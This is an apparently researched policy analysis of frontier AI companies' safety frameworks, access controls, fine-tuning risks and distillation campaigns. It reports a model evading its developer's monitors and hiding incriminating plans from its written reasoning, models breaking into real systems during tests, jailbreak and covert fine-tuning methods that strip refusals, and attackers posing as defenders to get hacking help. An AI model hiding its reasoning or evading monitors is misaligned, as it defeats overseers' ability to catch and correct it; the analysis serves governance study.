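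The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the host computer. It had also chained several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account. The announcement also declared the model's safeguards sufficient for release, and GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September.

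Whether this followed the framework depends on how one reads the word "halt". OpenAI never stopped all development of Astra. In its defence, the model was not formally rated Critical until 1 September, and the framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified a standard that the framework itself had not defined. The stricter controls could count as that standard, although a separate clause requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. On this reading, the formal rating required no halt, because the safeguards were ready when OpenAI announced the rating.

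The framework requires extra safeguards even for models that are only forecast to reach Critical, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, eleven days after OpenAI could no longer rule out a Critical rating, it was still planning the update. It therefore had a model that might be Critical before it had decided what safeguards such a model needed.

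The announcements also give little information about theft. *Path to Astra* identifies two routes to severe harm that the safeguards must cover: malicious people using the model, and the model acting without authorisation. It does not include theft of the weights. OpenAI did protect the weights more strongly, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encryption and tighter access controls for saved copies of the model. However, the descriptions do not specify which attackers these measures should stop. This was arguably the most important thing for a Critical security standard to specify, because a thief with an unguarded copy of Astra would have a tool for breaking into well-protected systems.

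The evidence on the other two routes was mixed. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyber attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring provide further protection. However, according to the system card, Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to try.

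The rule did have some effect. OpenAI told the public about the possible rating within a day, accepted what it called "great cost and delays", and now uses roughly 20% extra computing to monitor the work it covers. It is hard to know how much of this the threshold caused, because the longest pauses also followed the Hugging Face break-in. A company without any framework might well have slowed down after one of its models hacked somebody.

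That same month, by contrast, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its new 186-page Risk Report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a role reversal, since Anthropic had traditionally been more cautious in public than OpenAI.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

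None of the four rows in version 3.4 required Anthropic to do this. With this delay, the company used the freedom to pause that it reserved in April. Because the delay restricts training, no more capable set of weights exists for anyone to steal during those weeks. But Anthropic can also choose when to end the pause, and outsiders have no written condition against which to judge the decision.

The training delay would probably have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of its length. So small an effect is plausible when research continues inside the company and competitors carry on as before.

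The estimate measures timing, but the delay was meant to improve protection. A pause raises the safe capability ceiling only through the security work done during it. Six weeks is long enough to encrypt files, close accounts or fix monitoring, but far too short to go from SL3 to SL4 or SL5 if those levels take years to build. If Anthropic's next model needed SL4 or SL5, the delay would leave it almost as far above the ceiling as before.

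### The cost of admitting a threshold is crossed

If a rule would stop a company's most valuable project, the company has a reason to conclude that the project is still below the threshold. The company also designs the tests and can redefine the threshold, which makes that conclusion easier to reach. Between April and July 2026, Anthropic revised its automated research threshold twice and its new-weapons threshold once.

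Under the July revision, making Anthropic's progress dramatically faster than it would be without AI does not count as crossing the threshold if the overall rate is constant or slowing. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect runaway self-improvement, and that a steady rate gives no strong reason to expect it. This is a reasonable definition of runaway progress. It also means a company could owe most of its progress to AI and remain below the threshold, as long as its models could not yet replace the whole research staff.

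Companies sometimes err on the side of caution. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed it, and OpenAI announced, before it had finished testing Astra, that it could not rule out Critical. But both companies had protections they considered adequate by the time they released the models, so their caution did not prevent release.

A security requirement that nobody can meet puts pressure on a company either to avoid finding that a model has crossed the threshold or to change the rule. Nobody could meet Anthropic's requirement for security against states, and the company withdrew it before declaring that any model had triggered it. Anthropic gave other reasons for the change, and they may well have been the real ones.

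Adding lower thresholds with cheaper requirements could reduce the pressure, because a company would then begin the expensive work before it reached the threshold that would stop it. Anthropic says in version 3.4 that this may be sensible for automated research. It would suit weight security particularly well because the lead times are so long.

### Vague requirements

A company can also comply with a rule by interpreting it loosely. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, says that the High threshold for hacking is vague and that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the misuse safeguards. The critique expresses less concern about misuse of hosted models, because small incidents would probably come to light before large ones and the company could then withdraw the model. This reasoning does not apply to stolen weights, which the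 company cannot withdraw.

Vague wording led to a dispute in February 2026, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and with them California's new AI law, by releasing a coding model. OpenAI disputed the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). For High hacking ability, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against a misbehaving model before large-scale internal use, but the accompanying risk description concerns hacking ability combined with the ability to act alone for long periods. The requirement could therefore apply to every model with High hacking ability or only to those with both abilities.

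Anthropic argues that lists of specific controls for future models are "overly rigid", because nobody knows in advance which controls will matter. It now asks for a "strong argument" that named groups of attackers won't become much more dangerous. Its objection to lists has some merit, since one written in 2024 would not have covered the hacking agents of 2026. But people can easily disagree about whether an argument is strong, and Anthropic itself concedes that companies may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment.

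Naming a class of attacker is a workable compromise for weight security. A rule such as "Stop most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies" leaves the choice of controls open but still gives an outside tester something to test against. DeepMind's recommendations and Anthropic's recommendations for the industry name a class of attacker by citing RAND's security levels, but OpenAI's High standard does not.

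### Companies that grade themselves

Most of the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold work for the company that built it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and an oversight trust must also approve it.

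Both companies have started to use outside reviewers. In November 2026 OpenAI began placing assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce inside the company, with rules on conflicts of interest and publication, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Anthropic has promised an external review of its Risk Report if a model crosses the automated research threshold and the public version of the report omits important information. About once a year, it also commissions a check of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether its decisions were right. These arrangements make it harder to hide a bad finding, but none of them lets an outsider stop a training run.

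*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), the most detailed comparison of the policies, scored 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The criteria were demanding, since a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. The scores measure written policies, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy suggests.

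Nearly universal failings included having no numerical risk tolerance and no thresholds at which the company would pause development. A security level needs both to limit how capable a model can be. Nobody can say whether SL3 is enough for a given model without a risk tolerance, and if the company has no threshold for pausing, nothing happens when security falls short. Anthropic moved further from having such a threshold when it dropped its promise two months later.

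Laws could provide some of the missing enforcement, but they may also discourage specific promises. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's law and the EU code, and the watchdog based its February complaint on the idea that breaking a published commitment can be illegal. If so, a company that promises "we will halt at this threshold unless we reach SL4" takes on a legal risk that a company promising a "strong argument" largely avoids. Unless the law sets its own minimum, a company minimizes its legal risk by committing to as little as possible.

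## Deciding who may query or fine-tune a model

AI companies were restricting who could use their models several years before they wrote capability thresholds into policies. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and in 2020 it offered the more capable GPT-3 only through an API. In *Structured Access* (2022), the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane named this approach "structured access": the developer lets people use an AI system without giving them a copy. The approach aims to let people use the system's safe abilities while keeping its dangerous ones from becoming widely available.

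Shevlane argued that to control access to an AI system, the developer has to restrict what people do with it and stop them from escaping those restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Both are easier when the system runs in the cloud than on the user's own machine. Access rules therefore depend on weight security, since a rule about who may query a model does not stop someone who has a copy of the weights.

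### Five grades of access

| Access | What the holder can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | Send requests, with refusals and classifiers on | Block answers, keep records, close the account |
| Vetted use | Send requests with some safeguards off | Keep records, close the account |
| Customer fine-tuning | Change the model's behaviour with training examples | Screen the examples, test the result, delete the altered model |
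| Internal use | Query new models before release, often with fewer restrictions; some staff can also retrain them | Log and monitor use, require a second person's approval |
| Possession of the weights | Run, retrain and copy the model freely | Almost nothing |

These grades are only a rough ranking. An employee who can query a powerful unreleased model may be able to do more damage than someone who has downloaded the weights of a weak one. Access can also differ by subject, so a vetted security firm might use a model with its cybersecurity classifiers off but its biology classifiers still on.

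### What Fable 5 blocks

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the clearest example of two levels of access to one set of weights. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Fable has the classifiers described earlier and another that covers the development of frontier language models, including work such as designing AI chips or building pretraining software.

In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, and the app notifies the user. Through the API, Fable blocks the request and gives a reason, unless the customer has chosen to have another model answer. On blocked subjects, Fable therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8, which the public could already use.

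Hacking requests are particularly hard to sort, because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. After Anthropic relaunched Fable in July, Anthropic published the four classes its cybersecurity classifiers use:

- **Prohibited use** includes ransomware, other malware and sabotage of power or water systems. These offer far more to attackers than to defenders, and Fable should block all of them.
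- **High-risk dual use** includes writing working attacks and testing a network by breaking into it. This is normal work for a security firm with the owner's permission. Fable blocks it until Anthropic has better ways of limiting it to "known good actors".
- **Low-risk dual use** includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Fable allows many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
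- **Benign use** includes writing secure code, installing patches, analysing logs and taking malware apart to see how it works. Fable should block these only by mistake.

Anthropic calls the harmless requests it blocks out of caution a "safety margin", and it made this margin larger for Fable than for earlier models. To illustrate the effect with invented figures, suppose 100 of every million security requests are malicious, and a classifier catches 99% of those but also blocks 5% of harmless requests. It would stop 99 malicious requests and about 50,000 harmless ones. As long as attackers are rare, most of the people a strict classifier blocks will be defenders.

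Anthropic also tries to stop Fable from being used to find software flaws that other widely available models cannot find, but not flaws that they can. Its draft scale for grading jailbreaks likewise takes into account what other tools can find. In one hypothetical example, a jailbreak that made a model find the serious Log4Shell flaw in December 2021, before other tools could, would count as severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects that flaw.

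This is a test of marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do. It makes sense for a single release, since blocking Fable from finding a flaw that rival models find easily would mostly hurt defenders. But when a competitor releases a better model with weak safeguards, the test lets Anthropic relax its own safeguards, even though total risk has gone up.

### Who gets Mythos 5

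At launch, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software. It was also setting up a trusted access programme for biology, open to vetted users with specific beneficial projects.

An older Anthropic document describes how the company vets people who want to use models without the usual classifiers. Staff check by hand whether the applicant's organisation is legitimate, whether it follows Anthropic's policies and how well it protects its information. The last check matters because anyone who steals a partner's login gets the partner's access. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company has already seen attackers take over customers' accounts or API keys and use them against those customers. It caught several of these attacks only by examining many requests together.

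Vetting the user helps because a request often doesn't show who is asking or whether they have permission. In 2025 a hacking group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state told Claude it was carrying out defensive security tests. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the group then used Claude against about thirty organisations and had it do an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. A few intrusions succeeded. An identity check would have made this pretence harder to maintain, though a state could set up a convincing front company or recruit somebody at a real one.

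### What the two versions do to the ceiling

The earlier model of expected harm can illustrate what Anthropic gains by splitting access. Suppose the tolerance is 1 and the chance of theft is fixed at 1%. If nobody outside the company could use the model, the developer could accept a model whose theft would cause harm of up to 100. If public access without safeguards added expected harm equal to 20% of the harm from a theft, that limit would drop to about 5. If safeguards cut the 20% to 2%, the limit would be about 33.

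If the developer also lets 100 vetted partners use the model without those safeguards, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of causing as much harm as a thief, the limit falls from 33 to 25. With 1,000 such partners, it falls to about 8. This estimate is pessimistic because the developer can cut off a partner's access, unlike a thief's. Even so, a vetted programme uses up some of the tolerable risk, and the amount depends on how many people the developer admits as well as how carefully it checks them.

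Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 give some idea of the abilities at stake. Six teams, each with a PhD biologist and an expert in using language models, used the model to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the teams included plant disease specialists. Two of the three teams without a specialist produced better plans than all three that had one. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours. Six teams are too few to measure the effect precisely, and the project was beneficial, but the results suggest that Mythos 5 can substitute for some scarce expertise, which would also be useful to a weapons programme.

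Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for new biological weapons but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's unrestricted biology abilities, for instance by stealing the weights, though it had no indication that states were making this a priority. The two-version release therefore let Anthropic offer the public a more capable model, but it did not reduce the risk from having built the model.

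The record of misuse so far is encouraging but short. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cyber misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026, all involving Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are weaker than Fable. However, the public could use Fable for only about nine weeks of that period, and the cases include only the misuse that Anthropic detected. Anthropic considers Fable's cybersecurity safeguards extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. A bug weakened the biology safeguards on one product for a few days after launch, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* quotes the company's description of Fable's defences against deliberate bypass as "not yet highly robust".

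### Small programmes and large ones

Anthropic had used a simpler arrangement for Claude Mythos Preview in April. It did not release the model publicly, and its terms limited partners to cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model notes that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model. For the first time, Anthropic also reviewed a model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, because it worried that the model might damage the company's own systems.

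OpenAI has tried to reach more defenders through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme launched in February 2026 that lets individuals verify their identity and companies apply on behalf of whole teams. Verified users face fewer blocks on legitimate security work. In April, OpenAI gave users who passed stricter checks access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model trained to refuse less of this work.

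A programme for individuals can help a lone researcher who maintains widely used free software, whom a programme for large organisations might miss. But an identity check establishes only who somebody is, and many criminals could pass one. In the example above, going from 100 to 1,000 users cut the ceiling by two-thirds at the same level of risk per user. A large programme therefore needs either better checks on each person or tighter limits on what each can do. OpenAI's use of several tiers is a reasonable compromise because it restricts the most permissive model to fewer people.

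The programmes also differ in what a thief could take. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one set of weights, so a thief would get the same thing by stealing either. GPT-5.4-Cyber has its own weights, and a thief who stole them would have fewer refusals to remove. This probably makes little difference to a capable attacker, because removing refusals takes few resources.

### Why fine-tuning is riskier than querying

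A customer who can fine-tune a model may be able to remove its refusals once and then ask freely, whereas someone who can only query it has to get past them with each harmful request. Qi, Zeng and colleagues demonstrated this on OpenAI's fine-tuning service in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on a handful of harmful examples, for less than a dollar, undid much of its safety training. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the model's refusals somewhat, so a customer can make a model less safe by accident.

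Providers can limit fine-tuning in several ways:

- They can offer it only on weaker models. When Anthropic opened fine-tuning to customers of Amazon's cloud service in 2024, it did so for Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in that series.
- They can screen the training examples. OpenAI has used an automated moderation system for this since it introduced fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023.
- They can test the altered model before the customer gets to use it.
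- They can keep running classifiers on its inputs and outputs.

In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Halawi, Wei and colleagues showed that a customer could disguise harmful training well enough to pass both an inspection of the data and safety tests of the finished model. A provider that relies on these checks alone should assume that some customers will get a model that no longer refuses harmful requests. It should judge the risk from fine-tuning customers by what that model can do, as it would for a thief, but take into account that it can still monitor the traffic and delete the model.

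Fine-tuning can also add missing knowledge. If a developer has left dangerous biology out of the training data, a customer with the right documents might be able to put some of it back through the developer's own fine-tuning service. Screening the customer's data should work better against this than against disguised attacks on refusals, because restoring knowledge takes far more text, and a large file of virology papers is easier to notice. Still, the simplest safe policy for a developer's most capable models is to refuse customer fine-tuning in sensitive subjects, or to refuse it altogether. Customers who want a specialised model would then have to make do with instructions and examples in their prompts.

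### 133 million exchanges without a filter

Access rules protect only the routes the developer remembers to cover. Anthropic pays outside contractors to talk to its models and judge the answers, then trains on the results. In May 2025 it began releasing models with classifiers against biological weapons. According to The Next Web, the classifiers did not run on these contractors' traffic until April 2026. During those eleven months, about 50,000 people had access to the contractor platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

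The cause was a software flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The flag turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious requests, so no reviewer received an alert. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Anthropic admits that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated people its biology safeguards are supposed to stop. It adds that before April 2026, such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors testing Anthropic's models.

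With so many people, even a very small proportion with bad intentions matters. If one contractor in a million had wanted help with a biological weapon, and the contractors' intentions were independent, there would have been about a 5% chance that at least one of the 50,000 wanted such help.

Anthropic found no sign that this had happened. It had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent during the period, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 were deliberate attempts to test the models' safeguards. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen test conversations. They found a handful that might have had both harmful and harmless uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

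This is fairly good evidence, since Anthropic searched all the messages rather than a sample. Its main weakness is that staff read only what Sonnet had flagged, so they would have missed any harmful conversation that Sonnet misclassified as harmless. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. Even so, it has raised its estimate of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", because its first Risk Report had overlooked the contractor platforms. It also now thinks similar undiscovered problems are more likely.

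The contractors described earlier, who obtained an API key, exploited a separate flaw on the same platforms. They did not get weights or customer data, or break into Anthropic's core networks. But Anthropic then considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for the public, and for about two weeks it did not know that people outside its formal list of approved partners could use the model.

Approved testers can cause harm without meaning to. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests ran on other organisations' computers, and this happened because a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Checking who the testers were could not have prevented the break-ins. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has asked every organisation testing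 unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of the near-term risk from AI hacking comes from poor containment of the kind seen in these tests, and that any organisation can improve its containment without owning a frontier model.

### Employees and the chief executive

An employee with internal access can misuse a model without stealing it, and may be able to use a more capable model than any customer can. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no plans to release the internal model mentioned earlier, which its August Risk Report calls "Model 2". thezvi reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. While Model 2 stays inside the company, Anthropic's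 own staff are best placed to misuse it.

Anthropic has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of agents, and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These measures should help with carelessness, but they would do less to stop an employee who tries to evade them or a senior employee who can order someone to switch them off.

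For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that companies prevent even malicious insiders with the highest level of access from getting significant help in causing a catastrophe. A company would need an internal usage policy, with barriers and monitoring strong enough to stop anyone, including the chief executive and the most privileged engineers, from bypassing it. The company would also have to account for internal tools that have fewer restrictions than public products, and for someone secretly modifying a model.

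Banks do not let a single employee approve a large transfer. Similarly, an AI company could require approval from two people in different departments before a model's safeguards are removed, and store the logs where neither can delete them. A chief executive is harder to constrain because they can replace both people and rewrite the policy. Any control on them has to depend on someone they cannot dismiss, such as a board, an outside auditor or a regulator. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can demand an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, but according to The Next Web it did not do so for the August edition.

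The recommendation also applies late on Anthropic's own scale, only once a model can automate AI research. The recommendations for weapons abilities focus on customers, attackers and thieves, but a single employee with unrestricted access to a model that helps make weapons could already do great harm. Extending at least the two-person rule to such models would be a small burden, because few employees have a good reason to turn off the models' biology safeguards.

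### When a government decides

In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that Anthropic disabled the models for everybody because it could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones. Companies and government bodies in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

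The order came on 12 June, three days after Anthropic published the system card for Fable and Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that these actions together amount to a licensing system in practice.

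A government has some advantages as a gatekeeper. Its intelligence agencies may know which groups are trying to get a model, and it can apply the same rule to every company, so a cautious company doesn't lose customers to a careless one. It can also act within days, as one did in June.

However, nationality is a crude way to select users. Under the June rule, a French hospital would have needed a licence and an American criminal would not. The order also did nothing to reduce the chance of theft, because Anthropic still had the weights during the 19 days that the models were unavailable. If anything, cutting off a country's legitimate access gives its government more reason to steal them. A licence rule can lower the risk from customers, but reducing the risk of theft once a model has been built requires better weight security.

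### Whether restrictions disarm defenders

Many security professionals object that attackers will find capable models somewhere, so restrictions mainly hurt people who follow the rules. Open-weight models lend this objection some support. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated corporate network with weak defences. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. With their outer safeguards off, the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts.

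But the same assessment found a large gap on harder work. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 recent browser flaws, while the most capable closed models managed it on an average of 20. Restricting the closed models therefore denies attackers an ability that Kimi K3 did not show. It also gives defenders time to repair software before others can find the same flaws. The Next Web reports that Project Glasswing found 10,000 critical flaws in a single month.

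Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that AI now finds security flaws faster than organisations can fix them, and that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords. A hospital with these failings needs staff and time to install patches more than it needs Mythos 5. Fable will also help it patch systems, configure them securely and analyse an attack.

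The objection is stronger for organisations that write their own software. No Glasswing partner will examine a regional bank's private code, and Fable is supposed to block searches for the flaws that only the best models can find. The bank may have to wait until open-weight models catch up, and criminals will get the same ability on the same day. A head start helps only the defenders who are allowed access, which is a good reason to widen vetted access steadily during the months the lead lasts. Individual verification, which OpenAI offers, seems better suited to this than a short list of partners.

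### Whether restrictions concentrate power

Restricting a powerful technology also gives power to whoever controls the restrictions. Anthropic's block on frontier AI development, for example, is meant to avoid speeding up rivals that might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. This is a real safety concern, but the block also protects Anthropic's business, and the company's terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to build competing models. Anthropic says the classifier behind the block is narrow and should not affect the vast majority of AI research, but a start-up that disagrees has to complain to Anthropic, the company it hopes to compete with.

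Nobody can withdraw published weights from a terrorist group. This is the usual defense of letting developers control access, and it is a strong argument against publishing a model with Mythos 5's abilities, but it doesn't justify letting a company choose its users without any outside check. A developer could publish its vetting criteria, report how many applicants it rejects and let an independent body hear appeals, all without releasing the weights. These steps would take some time and might show impostors which checks to prepare for, but banks publish their account requirements despite the same problem.

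In a democracy, voters can remove a government that controls access to a model, but they need to know what it is doing. Foreign users have even less influence, since they cannot vote in the country that decides on their access.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guaranteed access, run models on computers within their own borders and keep open-weight models in reserve. But the supplying government could break its guarantee in a crisis, and open-weight models are still well behind the best closed ones at difficult cyber work. Few countries could train a frontier model of their own, because the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for such systems. For the next few years, most governments will probably have to defend their networks with models that another government can switch off.

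## How capability spreads without theft of weights

Other people can get a model with the same capabilities without stealing a developer's weights. They can train their own model on answers from the developer's model, which is called distillation. They can learn the research methods behind it from publications, employees or spies. They can also reach the same level through their own work and publish the result as an open-weight model.

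Anthropic accepts that its work speeds up its rivals. According to thezvi's summary of the company's August Risk Report, other developers distil Anthropic's models, use Claude to help build their own and pick up its research, and Anthropic's success attracts more investment to the field.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a "student" model, usually a smaller one, learns from a "teacher" model. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, the student can take on the teacher's skills with little loss of performance and at much lower cost. The method is common and legitimate when the teacher's owner allows it.

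The company training the student collects a large set of prompts, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. It throws out the bad ones and fine-tunes the student on the rest. For each answer, the training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to reduce

L = −Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where *x* is the prompt, *yₜ* is token number *t* of the teacher's answer, and *q* is the probability that the student gives to that token after reading everything before it. *L* is small when the student would probably have written the same answer itself. With enough varied examples, the student also starts to answer new prompts as the teacher would.

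Current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A student model can learn more from this reasoning than from the answer alone, so developers hide most of it from customers.

### What a student doesn't get

A thief with the weights can run the model the same day, while a distiller first needs a capable model of its own and the computing power to train it further. The thief can also see the score the model gives to every possible next token, while a customer usually sees only the token the software picked.

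Distillation also trains the student only on what the teacher model outputs, so if a classifier blocks answers about writing malware, those answers never reach the student's training data. This protection is incomplete. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September threat report, says the company's own experiments found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. Anthropic attributes this to better general reasoning, which it says improves a model's performance on nearly every task.

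The student model does not inherit the teacher's safeguards along with its abilities. The classifiers stay on the developer's servers, and a company collecting useful answers to train on has little reason to keep the refusals. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that the danger multiplies if the company then publishes the student's weights. The company can add its own safeguards to the student, but the original developer has no control over whether it does.

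### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude (Semafor, *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks*, 2026). In April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of copying American models on an industrial scale (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander" (PC Gamer, *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*).

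By September Anthropic was reporting much larger numbers. It had found campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February and gave totals for five of them. The daily averages below are calculated from its figures.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
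| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic has measured, peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each request included a fixed instruction that made Claude write its reasoning in the visible answer. Alibaba used the results to train its Qwen models. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another.

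Moonshot and DeepSeek got some of their training data by secretly passing their own customers' questions to Claude. The customers thought the answers came from Moonshot's Kimi or a DeepSeek model, and the companies saved exchanges for training. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's use of Claude from intermediaries who had recorded them. A rival could therefore still get a model's answers through ordinary customers, even if the developer blocked every account the rival owns.

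The same month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies consider distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development and say it saves the companies significant time and money.

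### How much the copying achieved

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much ability the companies gained. Moonshot and DeepSeek used some of their traffic to answer customers' questions, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up text it had already collected.

Parts of the advisory are also hard to reconcile with release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't come out until August and September. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain some of the discrepancy. The list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use.

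Raffel (2026), in *Updates, August 2026*, points out that people who accuse others of an attack are likely to exaggerate its danger, and that attackers are unlikely to explain their methods. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Still, Alibaba is unlikely to have kept replacing thousands of accounts to collect data it found useless. The campaigns probably helped a good deal, but "critical core" is a stronger claim than the published evidence supports.

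Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how quickly copying may work. The agencies say that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. When Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, Fable had been publicly available for less than three weeks in all, so any such data most likely went into the last stages of training. In the British and American test described earlier, K3 never managed the most serious kind of browser break-in. Fable's classifiers stop it from writing working attacks, so K3's failure is what one would expect if a student model learns only what the interface lets through. K3 might also have failed for unrelated reasons.

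According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking ability before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned instead to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model.

### When an attack counts as a success

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* sets two conditions for a successful distillation attack. The attacker must collect roughly 10,000 or more transcripts, and training on them must produce a real improvement on tests that Anthropic considers high-risk, in which a model carries out long tasks in coding, hacking or biology.

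The condition on volume excludes very little. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign collected 10,000 exchanges about every five minutes. The 10,000 figure may be too high, since 1,000 examples have sometimes been enough, as noted earlier. The improvement matters much more, and a developer can measure it by simulating the attack.

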